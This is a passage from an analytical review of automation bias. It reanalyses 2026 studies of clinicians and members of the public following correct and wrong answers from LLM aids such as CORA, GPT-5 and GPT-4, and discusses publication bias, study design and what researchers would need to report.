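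*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then with CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and has an LLM (Llama-4 Scout) choose an answer from what it finds. The physicians saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own answers.

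Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts also imply how many of the 736 decisions were on questions CORA got right.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right at first | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) |
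| Change in accuracy | +16.1 points | −18.5 points |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18.5 points compared with no advice. Compared with correct advice, the drop was 55.9 points, three times as large. The second drop is larger partly because CORA's correct answers raised accuracy and partly because its mistakes fell on questions that physicians also found hard.

When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up 17 of their 48 right answers (35%). The other six of the 23 lost answers must have been among the 473 that physicians had right when CORA was also right, a loss of about 1%. That 1% is a rough estimate of how often people would abandon a right answer without being misled. It's probably a little low, because an AI's agreement is a reason to keep an answer. Even so, such switching can explain very little of the 35%.

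Physicians kept about two-thirds of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues therefore describe the physicians' reliance as discriminating and distinguish it from the classic pattern of automation bias, in which people would accept nearly all advice and almost never keep a right answer against it. In the broader sense of the term, losing about a third of right answers to wrong advice is still automation bias, though far from total.

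When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. But the number of cases is small, and the researchers didn't assign the passages at random. A physician who was already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it. The study does show that displaying sources doesn't guarantee that people will catch mistakes, even when they have to rate each source before answering.

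GPT-5 appeared to do almost no harm in the kidney-disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues. The 97 participants, most of them nephrologists (kidney specialists), diagnosed complex cases in their own words, and an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top three. Participants without AI were right 37.2% of the time, while those who also saw GPT-5's suggestion were right in 57.5% of their final answers. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion (reported as 1.5%).

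The denominator of 69 is too large, because it seems to include every right first answer in the AI group, including the many for which GPT-5's suggestion was also right and couldn't have misled anyone. First answers in that group were right 25.4% of the time, and 69 is 25.4% of about 272, which is roughly half of the trial's 556 responses. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. If it was wrong equally often on the cases that participants got right, only about 16 of the 69 came with a wrong suggestion, and the rate would be one in 16, or 6%, still much lower than the 35% for CORA.

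The scoring may explain some of the gap. A participant who finds GPT-5's wrong diagnosis plausible can add it to a list of three, keep the right one, and still be scored as correct. A multiple-choice question doesn't allow this because the participant can choose only one answer.

In the nephrology trial, participants in the AI group also did worse before they saw any suggestion (25.4%) than the group without AI did (37.2%). They had somewhat less experience (a median of 10 years, compared with 15), and some of the difference may be chance. But people who know that an AI is about to answer may also try less hard. In that case, their first answers are a poor measure of how they would do without AI, and a count of switches from right to wrong would miss the cases in which they never worked out the right answer. The AI group's 20-point advantage over the group without AI is safer to quote than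 its 32-point improvement over its own first answers.

### Paying for a model and talking to one

Two other 2026 studies may appear to measure over-reliance but do not. In Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, some simple and some complex. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning 50 cents for each success.

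Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because an AI that fails at something easy is harder to predict.

People reacted only weakly to errors. Someone who cares only about the average payout, and expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, should bid 45 cents after seeing one error in ten and 25 cents after seeing five errors in ten. Actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. They were also lower than those figures throughout, especially for the best tool, which looks more like reluctance to rely on AI than over-reliance. Some of that caution was sensible, since people had to write instructions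 that worked and some dislike gambling. The experiment measures whether people want to use a model before they see its output. Participants didn't see the results of their own instructions until the end of the study, so they had no chance to accept a wrong one.

The other study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* and tested 1,298 members of the public. Participants tried to identify the likely conditions in medical scenarios and decide what to do, such as whether to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better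 than the control group.

The accuracy figures don't distinguish between participants ignoring right answers, which would be the opposite of automation bias, and following wrong ones. The models were 94.9% accurate when they received the whole scenario, and participants would have done far better by copying answers that accurate. But participants had to describe the scenario themselves, and if they left out an important symptom, the model may have given a wrong answer that they then followed. The control group also had help, so the study has no baseline for people without advice. It does show that a model's test score is a poor guide to the quality of the advice people end up using.

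### Do the older findings carry over?

Most evidence on automation bias comes from studies of aids that gave an alert, a score or a single answer. Anthis and colleagues write that it is unclear how far these findings extend to generative AI.

Findings on older aids may extend to LLMs because people can still save effort by not checking, as Lyell and Coiera argued for those aids. RheumNow describes a trial by Knitza and colleagues in which doctors using an LLM aid called Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds to make a diagnosis, compared with 206 seconds for those using their own resources. The doctors' confidence exceeded their accuracy and rose further with the aid, and exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance. The time saved doesn't prove that doctors skipped checks, because the aid also spares them from looking things up. The data-labelling experiment in the *International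 AI Safety Report 2026* is more direct evidence that effort matters, though correcting a long piece of prose may differ from correcting a label.

One reason for doubt is that people choose when to consult an LLM, whereas a prescribing alert appears unprompted. They might consult the LLM only when they are unsure, and so have fewer right answers to lose. Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians that choice and still found a large loss. But none of these trials compared people who had the choice with people who had to read the recommendations, so they can't show whether choice reduces the harm.

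Evidence from actual clinics is more reassuring but indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot used before consultations. A computer classifier could hardly distinguish doctors' notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's content directly. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but if PreA was seldom wrong, doctors could have accepted all its mistakes without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

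Another concern is that LLMs give fluent reasons for their mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closest to testing it. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

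| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed, when GPT-4's explanation was also wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |

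Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses no more often when GPT-4 gave lengthy reasoning than when it gave hardly any, and their accuracy improved most with the lengthy reasoning. They followed a wrong first choice far more often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses. Such a list resembles the way doctors normally reason, and perhaps it makes GPT-4 appear to have already considered the alternatives.

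These percentages are hard to compare because GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases in the first format, four in the second and seven in the third, so radiologists in different groups were responding to different mistakes. One very tempting wrong diagnosis could shift a percentage a lot. The measure also counts every match between the radiologist's answer and GPT-4's, including mistakes that the radiologist would have made alone. Even the briefest output was in fluent prose, so the experiment compares amounts of explanation and can't show whether fluent prose has a different effect from a bare alert.

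LLM errors are also more varied than those of older aids. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that earlier studies typically used models that predict one label, so researchers could treat reliance as accepting or rejecting that label. An LLM's answer can contain a right diagnosis, a wrong dose and an invented reference, and a reader may catch one problem and miss another. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, which is closer to an omission error than a commission error. Wang and colleagues report factual error rates that show such mistakes are common in clinical documents. Most of the trials described here avoided the problem by scoring a diagnosis or a multiple-choice answer. The studies described here did not test whether people miss more errors in long answers than in short ones.

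The last objection is that the models in these trials are old. Qazi and colleagues and the study of the general public both used GPT-4o, and even GPT-5 isn't current. By October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues were using the much newer GPT-6 Astra to read papers for AutoAnalysis. Researchers also didn't always test the strongest model they had. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout for their physicians because a clinic could run it on its own computers. On newly published case reports, CORA was right 62.2% of the time with Llama-4 Scout and 80.5% with GPT-5.

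A more accurate model gives people fewer wrong answers to follow. It might also make them check less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts, in which case each remaining mistake would do more damage. To test this, researchers would have to vary how often an LLM is wrong and count how many of its mistakes people accept. Anthis and colleagues varied the error rate but measured bids rather than accepted mistakes.

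When models are more accurate than the people using them, those people also have less accuracy to lose by following wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly on their own and 81.7% with help from AI. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both of the AI responses they saw, which is heavy reliance by most standards. But because they were right only about a third of the time on their own, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most about 33 percentage points, however readily they followed it. They switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

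*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. One form of assistance, which exposed people to the model's answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. People adopted the wrong answers more often than not, but apparently they would mostly have been wrong anyway. When a model becomes much better than its users, its wrong answers can lower their accuracy very little compared with no advice, even if they stop checking entirely.

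### Direction, ratio and break-even point

The direction of the effect seems to carry over from the older research, at least when people could have found the right answer themselves. CORA's wrong answers lowered physicians' accuracy below what they achieved alone, and the planted errors lowered it compared with correct advice. The results for GPT-5 and for the 122 low-confidence questions show little or no loss, so the direction isn't guaranteed for every task or scoring method.

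The ratio of 1.26 from the older clinical experiments applies much less well to other tasks. On the questions that CORA got wrong, physicians made 44 errors before seeing its answer and 61 afterwards, a ratio of 1.39. Treating the 44 as fixed and allowing for uncertainty in how often physicians kept a right answer gives a range of roughly 1.24 to 1.53. This range includes 1.26, but mostly by luck, because the ratio depends on how hard the task is. If people gave up the same 35% of their right answers on a task where they normally err 10% of the time, the ratio would be about 4.2.

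The share of right answers that people abandon would be a better measure to generalize from one task to another, but it also varies widely, from 35% with CORA to perhaps 6% with GPT-5.

The formula for break-even reliability also applies to a new aid, but its inputs have to come from that aid. CORA's right answers raised physicians' accuracy by 16.1 points and its wrong answers lowered it by 18.5, so it would break even if it were right about 53% of the time. It was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians gained overall even though they lost a third of their right answers on the cases it got wrong. If a better model were right 97.5% of the time and each mistake did the same harm, wrong advice would lower average accuracy by about half a point, compared with 2.3 points for CORA.

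That calculation works for multiple-choice questions but not for a patient summary with 20 true statements and one wrong dose, which is neither right nor wrong as a whole. Researchers would first have to decide whether to count documents, statements or only the mistakes that could harm a patient, and each choice would give the same model a different reliability.

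## Publication bias and why the effects vary so much

A pooled estimate can include only results published in enough detail to use. Publication bias distorts the estimate if researchers and journals favour striking results. For automation bias, it isn't obvious which results those are. A psychologist who studies the bias presumably has a more interesting paper if wrong advice does a lot of harm, while a company testing its own software would rather find little harm.

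### Looking for missing studies

The usual check for publication bias is a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its standard error. Precise studies cluster near the average and imprecise ones scatter widely, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with weak results were never published, one side of the funnel's wide end is empty.

Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 10 points. A small experiment with a standard error of 10 points needs a measured loss of about 20 points to reach statistical significance, and only about one in six such experiments would get one. If journals published only significant results, the published small experiments would show an average loss of about 25 points. Large experiments with a standard error of 3 points need a measured loss of only about 6 points, so about nine in ten would reach significance, and their published average would be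 about 10.5 points.

Egger's test fits a line through the funnel to check whether effects grow with the standard error. The line's slope should be near zero if small and large studies agree. A rank correlation test checks for the same pattern using only the rank order of the studies. Neither test can identify the cause of a lopsided funnel. In this field, small studies often test clinicians and large ones often test online workers, so a real difference between those groups could produce a lopsided funnel or hide one.

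Goddard drew a funnel plot of the four pooled clinical studies but considered them too few to assess publication bias. The plot is lopsided because the two least precise studies, by Sowan and by Southern and Arnsten, have the two highest risk ratios. Chance alone would produce that pattern one time in six. Egger's regression on the published counts gives a coefficient of 1.7, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 5.2. Extending the regression line to a study with no sampling error gives a risk ratio of 1.02, or almost no harm, but with an interval from 0.65 to 1.60.

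With only four studies, the rank test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. Four studies can fall in 24 orders, so even if the effects rose perfectly with the standard error, the two-sided p-value would be 0.08. The two studies with high ratios also differ from the others in design, so missing studies aren't the only possible explanation.

Tests for publication bias are more useful when more studies are pooled. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested both main averages in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of their meta-analysis. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of AI that explains its answers, and tested the comparisons of this AI with no support and with AI that gives no explanation.

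| Comparison | Results pooled | Egger's coefficient | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice, against no advice (Goddard's pool) | 4 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| People and AI together, against the better of the two | 370 | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| People and AI together, against people alone | 370 | 1.95 | 0.002 |
| AI with explanations, against no support | 38 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 68 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

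Only the gain over people alone shows clear signs of publication bias, and the rank test gives the same result. The average benefit of working with AI may therefore be smaller than 0.64, but we can't infer from this whether the loss from wrong advice is larger or smaller than it appears. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals care mostly about the comparison with people alone. They also argue that a preference for publishing gains couldn't explain why synergy is negative on average, which seems right.

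A model-averaged correction adjusts for publication bias without requiring the analyst to decide whether the bias exists. The analyst fits many models to the same data. Some assume no bias, some assume that journals favour significant results, and others assume that effects grow with the standard error. The final estimate is an average weighted towards the models that fit the data better. If the models fit about equally well, the correction is partial.

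Berger and colleagues used this method when they compared synergy with and without feedback. They gave publication bias a prior probability of 50%, and the data raised it to 55%, which is almost no evidence either way. For results where the AI explained its answers, the probability fell to 21%. But they set negative synergy as the expected direction, so they mainly tested for a preference for negative results. Vaccaro and colleagues thought a preference for gains was more likely, and the 55% is weak evidence about that.

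The evidence on language models is more limited. In AutoAnalysis, smaller experiments showed larger gains, the same warning sign of publication bias as in the 2024 meta-analysis. Wang and colleagues averaged too few studies to test for this bias, and Tretow and colleagues pooled 15, just above the usual minimum of ten. The online results file for Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis of aversion to AI omits the publication-bias tests and refers readers to the code.

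### Results that papers leave out

Researchers can also publish a study but leave out some of its results, or mention them without giving the numbers. This selective reporting may matter more here than publication bias, because harm from wrong advice is often a side finding in a study about something else. A funnel plot does little to reveal such omissions when they are unrelated to a study's size.

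Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, each chosen because it measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only about five compared accuracy with and without advice. If so few experiments on reliance make that comparison, experiments on other subjects probably make it less often.

Most researchers who know the right answers could report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. They may do so mainly when they notice that wrong advice did a lot of harm, which would make the published losses too large. The published losses would be too small if developers avoid the split when it would make their product look bad. Both ideas are conjecture, and both could be true, with the first seeming more likely in psychology and the second in tests of commercial software.

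Meta-analyses also leave out results when a paper doesn't report enough information to calculate an effect size. Vaccaro and colleagues asked authors for the missing information and excluded the study if nobody replied. They later told Berger and colleagues that they had excluded many studies for not reporting every performance figure, which left mostly research on human-computer interaction from after 2020. Haag excluded eight articles whose authors didn't supply a standard deviation and another 82 that had no suitable control group.

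Authors may be more likely to omit figures when they found no significant difference. If so, excluding their studies pushes the average away from zero, towards more harm in a pool of wrong-advice results and more benefit in a pool of average gains. This too is conjecture, but Vaccaro and colleagues ran a relevant check, leaving out results they had estimated from graphs or from information that study authors supplied. Average synergy was then −0.18 instead of −0.23, so incompletely reported results seem to have been slightly worse than the rest. If the studies with no usable figures were similar, true synergy is a little lower than the published average. The difference is small, though, and it concerns synergy rather than errors after wrong advice.

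Researchers who record agreement, switching, accuracy and confidence can also choose which to emphasize. That choice probably exaggerates whatever effect the paper is about, whether that is automation bias or the benefits of explanations.

### Online workers and professionals

Even a complete set of results would vary a great deal, and one suspected reason is who takes part. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. They argue that many participants in the nine studies had little reason to check the AI. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, earn more by finishing quickly, and some were judging matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

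The count of nine isn't reliable. The list of studies behind it includes one study twice, and the breakdown by participant type covers ten different studies. Ziadeh and Knoche also cite one of the studies elsewhere as finding little or no automation bias. The table uses their breakdown.

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 5 | 0 |
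| Domain experts, on a task unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on a task like their work | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

If the type of participant and task made no difference, all four negative studies would fall in the last row only about 3.5% of the time. But this is a vote count, and the studies of professionals may have been too small to detect the bias. The kind of task could also explain the pattern. Ziadeh and Knoche note that studies finding the bias often asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. All four studies they cite for this used Mechanical Turk workers, so the survey can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the people.

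All of this evidence comes from comparisons between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared types of participant this way and found no significant difference, but they measured synergy and the gain over people working alone, not errors after wrong advice.

The comparisons within studies are more convincing, although no experimenter can assign expertise at random. In the experiments by Dratsch, Kim and Rainey, less experienced readers lost more accuracy than experienced ones on the same images. On an identification task, the West Point group was less likely than the general public to follow wrong advice. These results support the view that knowledge of the task protects people, but not that professionals are safe in their own work. Even the most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study did much worse with wrong suggestions.

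Any future average will depend on who took part in the experiments. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About a third simulated the AI instead of using a real one. If online workers are easier to mislead, an average of such experiments would overstate automation bias in hospitals.

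### Realism of the task

Laboratory tasks differ from ordinary work in many ways besides who performs them. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice (56 studies, according to a summary on the website CHI 2026 map) and concluded that the field largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions. This is a criticism of experimental design and doesn't show how much realism changes the error rate.

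The largest meta-analysis can't provide that measurement either. Berger and colleagues recoded its 370 results and found that all of them came from artificial settings in which people had a single task. It therefore has no results from routine practice to compare them with, even between studies.

Artificial tasks could raise or lower estimates of automation bias. A participant who loses nothing by being wrong may accept advice that a doctor would check. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them, for example when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss. But participants also know they are being tested and rarely have other patients waiting, so they may check advice more carefully than a doctor at work would.

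### How often the aid is wrong

Experimenters plant far more errors than most aids in real use would make. Lyell and colleagues tested prescribing software that was faulty in half of the scenarios where students had it, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong. By contrast, the lung pathology model was wrong in only about 2% of assisted diagnoses.

Frequent errors might make people more careful, in which case experiments underestimate how readily people would accept a rare mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts this extra care, and Goddard's review cites older monitoring experiments in which people became more vigilant when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. Those experiments made the comparison within a study, but they measured complacency in monitoring rather than acceptance of wrong advice. The experiments on clinical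 advice and AI only allow comparisons between studies, which also differ in their participants, tasks and types of error, so their losses can't show what would happen to the same clinicians if the same aid made fewer mistakes.

The share of planted errors also affects what participants can reasonably conclude about the aid. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) examined whether experiments give participants enough information to work out the best response. Even when they do, researchers rarely compare participants' performance with the best attainable. Some treat 100% accuracy as the standard when even a perfectly rational person couldn't reach it. Others state how accurate the AI was in earlier tests, then show participants cases on which its accuracy is different.

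Suppose the clinicians in the invented X-ray example, who are right 80% of the time alone, learn that the aid is right 90% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, they will disagree with it in 26% of cases, and it will be right in 18 of every 26 of those. If they can't tell which cases it gets wrong, they do best to adopt its answer every time. They will then give up every right answer that it contradicts, but their accuracy will rise to 90%.

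Suppose the experimenter has made the aid wrong in half the cases without telling them. The same policy now lowers their accuracy to 50%, well below the 80% they would achieve alone. They would appear to have extreme automation bias, although they made sensible use of false information. Few experiments give the outcome feedback that could reveal how often the aid is wrong.

This objection applies to some experiments more than others. In the prescribing experiment, the claim that alerts were highly accurate was misleading, but students could have caught every mistake by checking the drug reference. A member of the public judging difficult images with no other source of information would find it harder to do better. Hullman and colleagues identify a flaw in how researchers interpret results, but they don't measure how much it inflates estimates of automation bias. That would require an experiment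 that gave only some participants accurate information about the aid.

### Risk of bias and the benefit of explanations

Poor methods can also make results differ. Haag's meta-analysis, which covered only tasks with right and wrong answers, rated every study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design, conduct or reporting that could distort the result. Explanations added little to AI advice (g = 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), although people with AI and explanations did considerably better than people with no support (g = 0.52, interval 0.28 to 0.76).

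| Risk of bias | Gain over AI without explanations | Gain over no support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| High | 0.28 | no studies |

In the comparison with AI alone, studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations, and the difference between risk groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The pattern reversed in the comparison with no support, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

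Only four studies had a high risk of bias, and because the comparison is between studies, those four may have shared some other feature that made explanations more useful. The ratings also involved judgement. Haag rated a study as low risk if its only problem was that it had no plan published in advance, because researchers in many of these fields rarely publish one. The middle group's result is less certain than it looks, because its published interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero, which doesn't match the reported p-value of 0.02.

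The result gives a reason to distrust small benefits from explanations. It doesn't show that poor studies exaggerate automation bias, because Haag pooled overall accuracy. Some of the same flaws could even hide the bias. For example, Haag found that researchers removed eligible participants after assigning them to groups. If a researcher removes people who answered too quickly, this may exclude those who accepted wrong advice without checking it, which would shrink the measured loss. That is conjecture, but reporting the results with and without the removed participants would test it.

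### What researchers would need to report

A proper pooled estimate requires every experiment to measure accuracy without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice, all on the same cases. In the simplest design, a third of the participants see a given case without advice, a third see it with correct advice and a third see it with wrong advice, and the groups rotate from case to case. Each case then serves as its own comparison, so differences in difficulty between cases can't be mistaken for an effect of the advice.

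Researchers who test a real aid can't choose where it makes mistakes, but they can report unaided accuracy separately for the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This removes the largest source of confusion.

When people answer before seeing the advice, researchers should also publish a count for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Raees and Papangelis list the eight combinations possible when each is either right or wrong. In the invented X-ray example, where 100 clinicians receive right advice and 100 receive wrong advice, the counts might be as follows.

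| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 20 |

Readers can use these counts to calculate the error rate after wrong advice, the negative consultations, the accuracy in each condition, and two ratios for which Campagner and colleagues give formulas. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice, here 60 of 80. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, here 15 of 20. A separate group with no advice is still necessary, because asking for a first answer can change how people treat the advice.

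Reporting only how people respond to wrong advice would make some remedies look better than they are. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

Papers also need to report how many different mistakes the aid made. Some of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500, but their meta-analysis, like most, weighted experiments only by the variation between participants. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a shared repository for raw data and interaction logs. With individual answers, an analyst could account for variation among both people and cases, and could include experiments that tested the same people under several conditions, which Haag had to leave out.

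Researchers would also have to describe their participants and tasks better to explain why results differ. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend recording years of experience, role and qualifications instead of asking people to rate their own knowledge. They found only one study that reported how complex its task was and only one that reported how clear-cut its cases were.

More experiments of this kind would make the estimate of the average loss more precise, but they would do much less to help predict the effect of a new aid. Suppose true losses against the no-advice baseline have a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly the spread of the losses measured by Lyell, Jabbour, Rainey and Agudo, and each new experiment has a standard error of 5 points. Ten experiments would estimate the average loss to within about 15 points either way, and 40 would estimate it to within about 7. But the prediction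 interval would shrink only from about 49 points either side of the average to about 41. To narrow it much further, researchers would have to find out what causes the differences by varying the information participants have, the stakes and the aid's error rate within the same experiment.
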